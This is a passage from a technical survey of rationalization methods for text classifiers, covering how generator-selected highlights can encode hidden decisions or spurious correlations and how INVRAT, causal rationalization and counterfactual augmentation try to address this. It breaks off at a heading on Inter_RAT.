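Their experiment tested whether people can understand how a generator selects words. They trained a HardKuma model and an RNP model on the five-class version of SST, then replaced one word at a time with a synonym, such as "author" for "writer". Human evaluators checked 100 of the replacements and judged that in 91 the sentiment had stayed the same and the original rationale was still adequate.

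| | HardKuma | RNP |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements that changed the selection | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Replacements that changed it by more than one word | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Selection changes at the replaced word itself | 29.6% | 78.3% |

These figures include only replacements that left the predicted label unchanged. With HardKuma, most changes in selection affected a word other than the one replaced, often five or more words away. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples of a model's selections, then tried to tell real selections from mismatched ones. They were right in 45 of 80 cases; guessing would get about 40 right.

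The results show that the selections are hard to predict, but not that the generator itself determines the label. If two words are almost equally useful, a small change in context can change which one is selected. Zheng and colleagues also counted any non-zero HardKuma value as a selection, so a word whose value fell from 0.01 to zero would count as a change. They did not test FRESH.

The best reply to their argument is that a private code fails when someone else reads the rationale. The crowdworkers who read FRESH's spans had never trained with the support model, but they identified the sentiment of 92 of 100 film reviews. If the spans had used a code based on one or two words, they would have had to guess. The version with positive and negative words would still pass this test, because those words mean the same thing to people.

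The objection therefore still applies to texts that contain both praise and criticism, where the choice of which to pass on may determine the prediction. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot show why it selects a particular rationale.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the problem lies partly in how people interpret explanations. People tend to attribute intentions to whatever produced an explanation. They may take highlighted words as a *summary*, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as *evidence*, chosen afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. A rationalizer doesn't guarantee that either interpretation is correct, because its generator may have reached a decision before selecting any words.

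One of their invented examples is a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The generator has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and then selects "disappointed". A reader would think the model had simply misinterpreted that word and would miss its bias against Iran. The guarantee of exclusion still holds for the predictor, which never received "Iran".

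They also looked for signs of such hidden decisions in real systems, using a separate classifier to predict each system's output from the mask alone, without any words. On SST, the classifier was right 59.7% of the time for RNP, 62.8% for HardKuma and 52.2% for FRESH, compared with 50% by chance. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, its accuracy was 69.1% for RNP and 54.2% for FRESH.

A mask also reveals the length of the text, which can itself be informative. On AGNews, FRESH's masks predicted its output 35.4% of the time, against 25% by chance. But text length and counts of punctuation and capitals from the full articles reached 41.4%, so the masks may not contain a code. These features were nearly useless on IMDB, which makes RNP's 69.1% harder to dismiss as evidence of a code. Jacovi and Goldberg note that even this doesn't prove that the predictor used the signal. FRESH's low figures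 on both film datasets are consistent with its training, which doesn't reward codes.

Their account of how readers misunderstand highlights is less well supported. They drew on research about human explanations but did not ask readers how they interpreted the highlights. A designer could also argue that a clear caption, such as "The predictor received only these words", would solve the problem. That caption would be true, but it is a much weaker claim than "These words are why the system decided this", and no one could use it to prove that "Iran" played no part in the decision.

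Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order of selection and prediction. A predictor first classifies the full text, a selector looks for words that support the result, and a check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The highlight is then genuine evidence for a decision already made, and accuracy does not drop. However, many highlights can pass the check, including a single word such as "nice".

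To make the highlights more useful, Jacovi and Goldberg let the user name a rival label and select words that seem to support it. The system then finds the smallest addition to those words that restores the original prediction. In one example, a model wrongly classified a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. It classified the story correctly without the headline, but restoring the word "Siemens" alone brought back the error. Zheng and colleagues object that such checks run the model on fragments, where its answers may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly anticipated this objection by including random fragments in the predictor's training.

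### Explaining a prediction from the full text

The self-training model by Brinner and Zarrieß also classifies the full text first. In the same pass, it produces a mask for each class, with values mᵢ between 0 and 1. Training then creates two altered copies of the text, where b is the vector of an uninformative filler word:

- Rationale copy: mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)b
- Complement copy: (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢb

The model classifies both copies. A mask is better if the rationale copy leads to the correct label and the complement copy gives that label a low probability. The classifier does not adapt to the altered copies, so it cannot learn a code. Each word's score also affects the mask values of its neighbours, which favours longer spans.

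On film reviews, the model reached a classification F1 of 97.5%, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary classifier and 93.0% for a two-player system like RNP. On abstracts about invasive species, the figures were 77.7%, 77.6% and 75.3%. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small lead over the ordinary classifier to variation between training runs. On both datasets, the model's masks also matched human annotations more closely than the other rationalizers' masks did.

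Its faithfulness scores need more caution. On the abstracts, its comprehensiveness was better than the two-player system's (0.697 against 0.367), but its sufficiency was worse (0.088 against −0.052). Training rewards masks for almost the same properties that the scores measure, so good scores partly reflect the training objective. Without a guarantee that unselected words are excluded from the prediction, a low mask value is only an estimate that a word did not matter.

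### Overdose reports with and without the full text

Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, measured the downside of the guarantee in a practical setting. Official confirmation of an overdose death in the United States can take months, while investigators' reports are available within days. The researchers used 9,263 reports to predict whether a death was an overdose.

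Their extractor looks for sentences about 18 features chosen by experts, such as injection equipment at the scene or a history of opioid use. Three large language models labelled the training sentences by majority vote, and a smaller network learned from those labels, so the extractor trains on the features rather than the overdose label. This partly answers both sets of critics, because each sentence is selected for a stated reason and the training does not reward hidden decisions about the label. Jacovi and Goldberg had written that no existing system isolated its selector from the final task in this way.

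A second language model then made the prediction. The table shows its macro F1 in per cent on the test reports.

| Text the predictor received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted sentences only | 77.8 | 76.5 |
| Full report only | 81.1 | 76.6 |
| Both | 82.9 | 83.1 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the extracts alone are not sufficient. That is true for Llama, which scored 3.3 points lower with the extracts alone than with the full report alone, but Qwen3 did almost equally well with either. Both models did best with the extracts and the report together, so the extracts help even when they add no new text. An existing rule-based system that uses experts' annotations scored 72.1, less than either model with the extracts alone. The extract-only version is therefore a realistic option for someone who needs to know exactly what the predictor read, although it scores five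 to seven points below the best version.

Experts can also correct the extractor. Their feedback raised its F1 for finding the right sentences from 60.2% to 68.4%, which still leaves many errors. Two published cases show why these errors matter. In one, the extracts mentioned a cut straw, a loose pill and what looked like crushed pills, but the model did not predict an overdose. Anyone who read the extracts could have questioned that answer. In the other, the death was an overdose, but the extracts said only that investigators had found no illicit drugs and that the family knew of no drug use. A reviewer who read only those sentences would probably have agreed with the model's wrong answer.

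## Invariant rationalization (2020) and spurious correlation

A rationale can contain exactly the text the predictor used and still give no reason for the label. For example, a predictor of a beer's smell score might rely on remarks about the palate, because beers that feel good in the mouth usually smell good too. This is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a label and text that is not a reason for that label.

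*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more serious example from criminal law. A defendant punches someone in a fight. The victim falls, hits his head and dies in hospital, although the defendant tried to revive him. The correct charge is manslaughter, but a model may predict intentional homicide because that charge is more common and often appears with words about violence and death.

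In 2020, Chang and colleagues presented INVRAT, short for "invariant rationalization". It is designed to exclude spurious text by checking whether the text predicts the label equally well in different parts of the data.

### Three sentences that predict equally well

Chang and colleagues begin with an example in which the MMI criterion fails even with perfect training. A beer review contains three sentences, each either favourable or unfavourable:

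- The smell sentence, X₁, influences the smell score Y.
- The overall verdict, X₂, follows from the score.
- The palate sentence, X₃, has no direct link to the score but tends to agree with the other two sentences.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 reviews have a favourable smell sentence. The score matches the smell sentence 90% of the time, so 450 of these 500 reviews have a high score, as do 50 of the other 500. The verdict matches the score 90% of the time, so it is favourable in 450 of the 500 high-scoring reviews and 50 of the 500 low-scoring ones. A review with a favourable verdict therefore has a high score with probability 0.9, the same as a review with a favourable smell sentence.

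The palate sentence matches the other two when they agree, and is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable when they don't. Among the 500 high-scoring reviews, the other two sentences are both favourable in 405, both unfavourable in 5 and split in 90. The palate sentence is therefore favourable in 405 + 45 = 450 of them and, by symmetry, in 50 of the low-scoring reviews, so it too predicts the score with probability 0.9.

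Each sentence thus carries 0.53 bits of information about the score. If the rationale can include only one, MMI does not favor the smell sentence. More data or a better gradient would not break the tie, because the two sentences are equally informative under the true probabilities.

An exact tie is artificial, but weaker correlations can also cause problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, give an example in which a good brand tends to make a beer both smell and taste good. The remark about smell predicts the smell score 90% of the time, and the remark about taste predicts it 75.6% of the time. The smell remark is the better choice, but joint training can get stuck on the taste remark, as in interlocking, because it is far better than irrelevant text. If the rationale has room for both remarks, the spurious one can still be selected because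 it adds information.

### A second environment breaks the tie

Chang and colleagues separate the three sentences using an idea from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They divide the data into environments, which are subsets between which some correlations differ. A predictor that relies on the true cause of the label should be the best one in every environment. For beer reviews, they suggest using the brand as the environment, since some brands are better in appearance and others in palate.

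The second environment in their example differs only in that the smell sentence is favourable in 600 of 1,000 reviews instead of 500. There are now 540 + 40 = 580 high scores. The verdict still matches the score 90% of the time, so it is favourable in 522 high-scoring reviews and 42 low-scoring ones. The probability of a high score given a favourable verdict is now 522/564, or 0.926, and the probability of a low score given an unfavourable verdict is 378/436, or 0.867. For the palate sentence, the corresponding probabilities are 531/582, or 0.912, and 369/418, or 0.883.

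| Sentence | First environment, favourable / unfavourable | Second environment, favourable / unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.900 / 0.900 |
| Overall verdict | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.926 / 0.867 |
| Palate | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.912 / 0.883 |

Only the smell sentence keeps its predictive value, because the rule that leads from smell to score has not changed. The verdict is a consequence of the score, so the score inferred from the verdict depends on how common high scores are.

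INVRAT therefore adds a condition to the MMI criterion:

maximise I(Y; Z) subject to Y ⊥ E | Z,

where E is the environment and ⊥ means "is independent of". Once the rationale is known, the environment must provide no further information about the label.

This example rules out replacing the smell sentence with the verdict, but not selecting both. When both are favourable, the score is high with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988, in either environment. The pair therefore satisfies the condition. In the first environment, it provides 0.74 bits of information about the score, compared with 0.53 for the smell sentence alone, so both are selected if the length limit allows. Excluding the verdict would require environments where it depends on the score in different ways, such as one with reviewers who care little about smell. Chang and colleagues' general model allows such differences,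 but their numerical example does not include them.

### Two predictors and the gap between them

INVRAT has a generator and two predictors. Both predictors receive the rationale, and one of them also receives the environment. Write L_without for the lowest cross-entropy that a predictor can reach from the rationale alone, and L_with for the lowest that it can reach from the rationale and the environment. The generator minimises

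L_without + λ · h(L_without − L_with),

where h is an increasing function, such as h(t) = t, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The generator also has to keep the rationale short and unbroken.

If both predictors are flexible enough, their losses equal the corresponding entropies, and the gap is

H(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z, E).

This gap is never negative, because extra information cannot increase uncertainty. It is zero exactly when the label is independent of the environment given the rationale, the condition INVRAT needs to enforce. Suppose the generator selects palate remarks that predict the smell score better for one brand than for another. The predictor that receives the brand as input can adjust for this difference, but the other predictor cannot, and the resulting gap increases the generator's loss. After training, only the predictor without the environment makes predictions, so new reviews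 need no environment label.

The test works only if the predictor that receives the environment uses it. Otherwise, the gap looks like zero whatever the generator selects. Chang and colleagues write that the shift from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to expose the spurious sentences. That is true with exact probabilities, but the gap can be tiny. If each environment supplies half of the reviews, the two entropies for the verdict are 0.4673 and 0.4656 bits. A gap of 0.0017 bits could easily disappear in the noise of neural network training.

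### What the minimax theorem assumes

Chang and colleagues also prove that when test data come from an unknown environment, the smell sentence alone has the lowest worst-case loss of any combination of the three sentences. The worst case is set by an imagined opponent, who chooses how often the smell sentence is favourable, how the verdict depends on the smell sentence and the score, and how the palate sentence depends on the other two. The opponent cannot change how the score depends on the smell sentence.

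Suppose a predictor has learned that a favourable verdict means a high score with probability 0.9. The opponent can make every verdict contradict the score, which raises the loss to −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits per review, compared with 1 bit for assigning probability 0.5 to each outcome. The loss for the smell sentence stays at 0.47 bits. For combinations that include the smell sentence, the opponent can make the other sentences unrelated to the score, so they add only noise.

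The theorem assumes plenty of training data, a sufficiently flexible predictor and training that reaches the global optimum. It also assumes that the causal model is right, which is harder to defend. BeerAdvocate users write the review and choose the rating themselves, so the beer's actual smell may cause both. A harsh group of reviewers might then give three stars to a smell they describe in the same words as everyone else, and the relationship between sentence and score would differ between environments.

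Researchers also disagree about the direction of causation between the text and the label. The 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues assumes that the label does not affect any part of the text, whereas in INVRAT's model the score affects the overall verdict.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem shows only that the smell sentence is the safest rationale, not that two training environments and a penalty on the gap will find it. Using that sentence alone also reduces accuracy when the test data resemble the training data, because the verdict would then help the predictor too.

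### Planted punctuation in film reviews

In the first experiment, Chang and colleagues split 25,000 IMDB training reviews into two halves, which they used as environments. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review. In one half, 90% of the positive reviews got a comma and 90% of the negative ones got a full stop. In the other half, both figures were 70%. Overall, the punctuation mark matched the label 80% of the time.

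They reversed the correlation in the test data, so the mark matched the label in only 10% of the examples in one half and 30% in the other. In the validation data, which they used to choose the settings, the mark matched the label 50% of the time, so it didn't help predict the label.

| Model | Mark in the rationale | Test accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | always | 78.00% | 82.90% |
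| RNP | 78.24% | 72.25% | 78.90% |
| INVRAT | never | 87.05% | 86.65% |

MMI favours the mark because it adds information about the label and takes up only one token. RNP's predictor and the full-text model both learned to rely on it and lost accuracy when the correlation reversed. INVRAT never selected the mark, and its test accuracy was nine points higher than the full-text model's, so leaving out text improved the predictions here.

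The conditions were favourable to INVRAT, however. A comma indicates a positive review with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. For a rationale that contains only the punctuation mark, the gap is therefore 0.047 bits, nearly 30 times the gap for the verdict in the beer example. If the mark had matched the label 80% of the time in both environments, the gap would have been zero and INVRAT would not have learned to drop it. The validation data also helped, because they favour settings under which a model ignores the mark. Someone who didn't know about a spurious correlation would not have such data, although RNP had the same validation data and still failed.

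The three-player game would do worse than RNP here. If the mark stays in the complement, the complement predictor can get 80% of the training labels right from the mark alone, so the generator is trained to move the mark into the rationale. Chang and colleagues considered this failure so obvious that they left the three-player game out of the experiment.

### Beer reviews with correlated ratings

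Lei and colleagues had discarded most of the beer reviews to weaken the correlation between ratings. Chang and colleagues instead trained on the reviews in which the ratings agreed most closely. For each aspect, they fit a linear regression to predict the rating from the ratings of the other aspects, leaving out the overall score. The quarter of the reviews with the smallest prediction errors became the first environment, and the next quarter became the second. They took 5,000 training reviews with balanced labels from each environment, and the validation data from the half with the largest errors.

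Every model had to select one unbroken span of 10, 20 or 30 words. The table shows rationale F1 in per cent.

| Words | Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | RNP | 8.07 | 20.30 | 21.40 |
| 10 | Three-player game | 9.50 | 32.57 | 10.65 |
| 10 | INVRAT | 29.43 | 32.36 | 24.86 |
| 20 | RNP | 12.31 | 34.25 | 21.60 |
| 20 | Three-player game | 14.47 | 35.81 | 22.63 |
| 20 | INVRAT | 53.48 | 42.62 | 48.00 |
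| 30 | RNP | 29.29 | 48.02 | 24.47 |
| 30 | Three-player game | 14.03 | 39.67 | 28.18 |
| 30 | INVRAT | 60.70 | 53.75 | 33.87 |

INVRAT had the highest F1 in every setting but one of the nine, smell with 10 words, where the three-player game led by 0.21 points. Its largest gains were for appearance. With 10 words, RNP's precision on appearance was 13.5%, below the roughly 18% expected from random selection, so RNP was mostly selecting remarks about something else.

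Accuracy again did not reveal the problem. With 20-word rationales for appearance, the three-player game predicted 82.56% of the validation labels correctly and INVRAT 81.30%, although INVRAT's F1 was 39 points higher. Crowdworkers who read only the rationale and guessed which aspect it was about did best with INVRAT for every aspect and length.

INVRAT's results were uneven. For palate, recall fell from 52.8% with 20 words to 46.9% with 30, although a longer span should cover more of the marked text. Chang and colleagues also needed several random initialisations to avoid poor solutions.

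Later comparisons were less favourable to INVRAT. The 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues compares methods on the original, correlated beer data, with rationales of about 10%, 20% and 30% of the words. INVRAT beat RNP in seven of nine comparisons but lost on smell at 20% (37.5% against 43.5%) and at 30% (33.8% against 36.4%). FR, which uses no environments and was designed to counter degeneration, scored higher than INVRAT in all nine. The INVRAT figures come from Yue and colleagues and the FR figures from Liu and colleagues, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. Still, FR's lead suggests that some of what looks like spurious correlation in these data is a problem with joint training.

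INVRAT's advantage over RNP was small on other data. Yue and colleagues report a rationale F1 of 28.3% for INVRAT and 24.1% for RNP on film reviews. On Chinese criminal cases, INVRAT predicted 85.4% of the charges correctly and RNP predicted 85.1%. Three annotators with knowledge of law and computer science rated INVRAT's rationales 3.57 out of 5 on average and RNP's 3.49.

### Where the environments come from

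INVRAT needs environments in which the spurious correlations differ but the true one stays the same. In both experiments, Chang and colleagues used information about the spurious text to build these environments. They planted the punctuation themselves, and they sorted the beer reviews by how closely the other aspects' ratings tracked the target. They suggest grouping reviews by brand as a more realistic option, but they did not try it. Their sorting, like Lei and colleagues' filtering, requires ratings of the other aspects.

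*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, a 2021 application of INVRAT, likewise assumes that spurious features vary in predictive power between environments while real reasons do not. Yue and colleagues object that environments are hard to observe and obtain in rationalization.

*ZIN* (2022) proves that the joint distribution of inputs and labels alone cannot identify the invariant features. For example, two processes can produce exactly the same data even though the invariant feature is a digit's colour in one and its shape in the other. Causal methods that use a single environment therefore have to make other assumptions.

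The theory in *Invariant Risk Minimization* requires the number of environments to grow with the number of parameters in part of the model, although two environments were often enough in that paper's experiments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the training condition and beat the best invariant predictor in some environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that a practical version of the method can fail even with representative environments, because it tests for something weaker than invariance. This last criticism does not apply directly to INVRAT, which compares two predictors instead of using that test.

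Another objection, from Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, is that adding a penalty to MMI still leaves spurious text with a lower total loss than meaningless text unless the penalty is large. In the planted punctuation example, selecting only the mark gives a loss of 0.72 bits and a gap of 0.047, while selecting meaningless words gives a loss of 1 bit and no gap, because the labels are balanced in both environments. With h(t) = t, λ has to be about 6 before the mark becomes the worse choice. With a smaller λ, a generator that starts with meaningless words can lower its total loss by selecting the mark instead. If λ is very large, the penalty dominates, and it does not distinguish real reasons from meaningless words, since both have a gap of zero.

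Invariance does not prevent degeneration either. If the generator infers the score from the smell sentence and signals it by selecting a full stop, the signal can be equally reliable in every environment. The gap is then zero, even though the rationale explains nothing.

### Explaining the model and explaining the label

When RNP highlights the planted comma, it correctly identifies text that the predictor used. The comma was part of the predictor's input, and the drop in test accuracy shows that the predictor relied on it. But the comma is no reason to call a film good, so a spurious rationale can faithfully report what a flawed model used without showing what determines the label. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that MMI rationales may fail to explain the underlying relationship while still "faithfully reporting the model's behavior".

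*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws the same distinction for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. A person whose loan application was rejected wants to know which features led the model to reject it, even if they were bad grounds for rejection. A biologist uses the model only to find out which genes matter. The paper finds that these two purposes suit different ways of computing the values. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance without access to the model, so it can aim only for explanations true to the data.

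Rationalizers are meant to explain both the model and the data. The guarantee of exclusion concerns the model, while rationale F1 compares the selection with what people regard as the reason for the label. Liu and colleagues describe rationalization as "data-centric", meant to explain the connection between a text and its label rather than the output of a particular model. By that standard, selecting a palate remark for a smell score is an error. For someone checking a model before using it, the same selection is a useful warning, as Dai and Goebel argued about the hospital's name in a cancer diagnosis.

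INVRAT serves the data-centric aim by training a different model. If it worked as intended on the cancer data, its rationales would omit the hospital's name. That would make the new classifier better, but anyone who used those rationales to explain a classifier already in use would miss that classifier's bias.

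## Causal rationalization (2023) by necessity and sufficiency

INVRAT needs data divided into environments, whereas Zhang and colleagues look for causal rationales in a single dataset. Their method, causal rationalization (CR), estimates how much the probability of the correct label would drop if one selected word were missing. Training then rewards the generator for selecting words whose absence would cause a large drop.

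### Potential outcomes for a selected word

Potential outcomes are the results that would follow from different choices in the same situation. A patient has one potential outcome with a drug and one without it, and nobody can observe both. In CR, the choice is which words to select, and Y(M = m) denotes the label a review would receive if someone judged it only from the words that mask m selects.

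Zhang and colleagues assume that a labeller reads the text, marks the words that matter and then chooses the label from the marked words. This simplifies what happens on BeerAdvocate, where the reviewer both writes the text and gives the rating. But it makes the question precise. Suppose that 100 labellers judge the invented beer review from its seven-word rationale, and that we also know how each would have judged it without "inviting":

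| Smell score with "inviting" | Smell score without it | Labellers |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 60 |
| High | Low | 35 |
| Low | Low | 5 |

Three probabilities describe the role of the word:

- Probability of necessity (PN): of the 95 labellers who give a high score with the word, 35 would not do so without it, or 37%.
- Probability of sufficiency (PS): of the 40 who would give a low score without the word, 35 give a high one with it, or 88%.
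- Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS): for 35 of all 100 labellers, the score is high with the word and low without it, or 35%.

Zhang and colleagues define these for a whole mask m, a label y and a fixed text x:

- PN = P(Y(M ≠ m) ≠ y | M = m, Y = y, X = x)
- PS = P(Y(M = m) = y | M ≠ m, Y ≠ y, X = x)
- PNS = P(Y(M ≠ m) ≠ y and Y(M = m) = y | X = x)

Zhang and colleagues change one word of a rationale at a time, because there are too many ways to change several at once. A seven-word rationale has 127 alternatives that leave out at least one of its words, and the number roughly doubles with each additional word. The conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency (CPNS) of word j is the probability that the label is y with the current mask but not y when only Mⱼ, the word's mask value, is flipped. A rationale's score is the geometric mean of its words' CPNS values, since a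 plain product would shrink as rationales got longer.

### Three assumptions and a lower bound

Real data never contain the table above, because nobody records how the same labeller would have judged the review from different words. Estimating CPNS from data takes three assumptions:

- Consistency: if the labeller used mask m, the recorded label is Y(M = m).
- No hidden confounding: once the text is known, the choice of words is independent of the potential labels. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the text contains all the relevant information.
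- Monotonicity: removing a selected word never turns a wrong label into the right one.

If all three hold, the score is a simple difference:

CPNSⱼ = P(Y = y with word j) − P(Y = y without word j).

For "inviting", that is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Monotonicity often fails, especially early in training, when the generator still selects misleading words. Without it, the data no longer determine the score. The same totals of 95 and 60 would arise if 40 labellers switched from high to low and 5 switched from low to high. The true score could then be anything from 0.35 to 0.40, but never less than the drop in the total. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the lower bound

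max(0, P(Y = y with word j) − P(Y = y without word j)).

If removing "and" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, the bound is 0.01. If removing a word raises the probability, the bound is zero.

### Training with flipped words

CR has the usual generator and predictor, each built from BERT, with Gumbel-softmax sampling and VIB's length penalty. After the generator has selected a rationale, the algorithm draws a random sample of the selected words, equal in number to 5% of the text's length. For a 100-token review, that is five words. The predictor processes the rationale once as it stands and once without each sampled word, and the drops in the correct label's probability give the estimates dⱼ. Training minimises

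prediction loss + λ · length penalty − μ · average of log(dⱼ + 1),

with μ = 0.1. The added 1 prevents the logarithm of zero. Zhang and colleagues write that this constant has no influence on the optimisation, but it changes what the term rewards. The geometric mean of 0.35 and 0.01 is 0.06, so one useless word ruins the score. With the 1 added before averaging and subtracted again afterwards, the result is 0.17, close to the ordinary average of 0.18. The training term therefore tolerates useless words much better than the definition does.

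The term also trains the predictor, so the predictor can increase the term by becoming more sensitive to the loss of any single word, even if the selection stays the same. Zhang and colleagues name the computation required for the flips as the method's main limitation. A hotel review in these experiments averages 709 tokens and would need about 35 extra passes through the predictor.

### Results on reviews and medical claims

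The main experiment used beer reviews of up to 120 tokens, with 200 annotated test reviews per aspect and five random seeds. At test time, every method selected the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues put a comma or a full stop at the start of each training and validation review, and this mark matched the label 80% of the time. The last two columns show how often each method selected the mark in the validation reviews. All figures are percentages.

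| Method | F1, appearance | F1, smell | F1, palate | Mark selected, smell | Mark selected, palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 | 97.4 | 55.7 |
| VIB | 26.8 | 30.1 | 23.6 | 97.6 | 23.2 |
| A2R | 25.9 | 29.8 | 25.4 | 60.7 | 39.7 |
| FR | 23.7 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 41.2 | 11.6 |
| INVRAT | 26.7 | 28.3 | 23.8 | 40.3 | 7.2 |
| CR | 28.0 | 39.0 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 3.0 |

VIB is the most informative comparison because CR uses the same length penalty and adds the causal term. Adding that term raised F1 on smell by about nine points. On appearance and palate, CR led the best baseline by just over one point, which is within the spread between seeds. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for scattered selections, all the methods improved, and CR still led on every aspect, with 49.1% on smell against 41.2% for A2R.

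With the planted marks, CR did far better than RNP and VIB but only slightly better than INVRAT and FR. INVRAT's low figures are odd, because nothing in its method should make it drop a mark that was equally reliable throughout the data. FR has no mechanism for resisting spurious correlation. Something other than causal reasoning, perhaps the choice of training settings, must explain much of why INVRAT and FR did better than RNP.

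The medical test used insurance claims from 40,000 patients, a quarter of whom had geographic atrophy, a disease of the retina. The task was to identify these patients from sequences of 100 to 150 diagnosis and treatment codes. CR had an AUROC of 84.3%, compared with 84.2% for FR, 84.0% for VIB and 83.3% for RNP, so the causal term made little difference to prediction. No expert had marked the relevant codes, so Zhang and colleagues show examples and argue that CR's selections make more clinical sense. For one patient, CR selected codes for a defect in the field of vision, an irregular heartbeat and type 1 diabetes, all risk factors. But VIB selected codes for the same three conditions, and both methods also selected irrelevant codes.

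### FR with a lower learning rate

Zhang and colleagues also report a result that weakens their comparison of CR with FR. They had trained FR with a higher learning rate than CR because FR's accuracy fell at the lower one. When they reduced FR's learning rate, its rationale F1 on the ordinary reviews rose from 28.0% to 35.4% for smell and from 22.4% to 31.8% for palate. On palate, FR's F1 was then five points higher than CR's, and its accuracy was also higher, at 80.0% against 75.7%.

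On the reviews with planted marks, three retuned versions of FR all had a higher F1 than CR on both aspects, but most had lower accuracy. The version with the best F1 on smell scored 42.7% against CR's 37.8%, but predicted only 65.3% of the labels correctly, compared with CR's 85.0%. On palate, halving the training epochs was enough for FR to beat CR on both F1 (32.6% against 23.8%) and accuracy (76.3% against 73.0%). CR's clearest remaining advantage is on smell, where it combines good rationales with good predictions.

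### Why A2R scores 29.8% here and 70.0% elsewhere

When Yu and colleagues introduced A2R in 2021, its F1 on smell was 70.0%. Their system selected whole sentences, and the annotations also mark whole sentences or long stretches of text. In the invented beer review, selecting the smell sentence would give an F1 of 100%. Under the 10% rule, a rationale for this 24-word review has only two words. If they are "really inviting", precision is 100% but recall is 2/9, so F1 is 36%, even though the choice is excellent.

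The length limit explains only part of A2R's low score. People marked 15.9% of the tokens in the smell reviews, so a model that selected 10% of the tokens without a mistake could reach an F1 of about 77%. A2R's precision was 51.2%, so almost half of the tokens it selected were wrong. Using BERT probably lowered the score, as it does for RNP. Leaving out the penalty for scattered words probably lowered it too, since adding the penalty raised A2R's F1 to 41.2%.

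### Learned cues and redundant words

CR's theorem is about the words that a labeller used, which nobody recorded. The algorithm substitutes the generator's mask for those words and takes the probabilities from its own predictor. It therefore measures how strongly the predictor depends on a word, and a predictor can depend on tokens the labeller never used, such as a planted comma.

Suppose that the labels are balanced and the comma indicates the correct label 80% of the time. If the rationale contains only the comma, a well-trained predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 with the comma and 0.50 without it. The comma therefore scores 0.30, almost as much as "inviting" did. If the rationale also contains real evidence that would give 0.95 by itself, and the evidence and the comma are independent given the label, the two together give 0.987 and the comma scores only 0.04. The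 causal term thus scores real evidence higher than the comma once both are in the rationale, but a generator that starts with the comma alone still gets a good score.

Liu and colleagues found that joint training can create codes even in clean data, and the same problem arises with these codes. If the generator selects a full stop to signal a good review, removing it lowers the predicted probability, so the full stop looks necessary and sufficient.

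Zhang and colleagues' measurements also show that a high CPNS does not reliably indicate causal text. On the ordinary test reviews, FR had the lowest average CPNS of the methods they compared, even though it selected the planted marks much less often than RNP. They suggest that FR selects cautiously and misses some necessary words. They also accept that CPNS cannot be the only measure of a model's quality.

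Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. In Liu and colleagues' food review example, "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to show the sentiment. Suppose the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.97 with both "delicious" and "like", 0.95 with either one and 0.50 with neither. When both are selected, each word scores 0.02, about as little as a filler word. If the generator selected only "delicious", that word would score 0.45.

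Zhang and colleagues want rationales without redundant words, so a preference for one of the two is partly intended, but an annotator would mark both. Testing groups of words would reveal the redundancy but require the extra computation that the one-word version avoids. The effect also appears in the experiments, where the average CPNS fell as the share of selected tokens rose from 1% to 20%, because each word mattered less when more of the others were present.

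### Generating reviews with the opposite label

Another way to weaken a spurious correlation is to change the training data. In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2021) train a rationalizer, replace its selected text with generated text of the opposite class, and reverse the label. "Smells great" might become "smells awful" while the remarks about the palate stay the same. A language model trained separately for each class writes the new text, so the method needs no human rewriting.

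Suppose that in 1,000 reviews the smell sentence and the palate sentence both always match the smell score, so MMI provides no basis for choosing between them. The first rationalizer selects the smell sentence in 700 reviews and the palate sentence in 300, and the generator writes a reversed copy of each review. In 700 copies, the new smell sentence matches the new label and the old palate sentence contradicts it, while the opposite is true in the other 300. Across all 2,000 reviews, the smell sentence now matches the label in 1,700, or 85%, and the palate sentence in 1,300, or 65%. Training a second rationalizer on these data therefore favors the smell sentence.

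This works only if the first rationalizer is wrong less than half the time, a condition Plyler and colleagues derive for two equally informative signals. With 600 errors in 1,000, the palate sentence would match the label 80% of the time and the smell sentence 70%, so the new data would strengthen the mistake. The generated text must also express the new label without changing anything else. Plyler and colleagues report that the augmented data led to rationales that better captured the intended signal. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) builds on this work by repeating the augmentation, which makes sense because a better rationalizer makes fewer errors in the next round.

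### Backdoor adjustment in Inter_RAT

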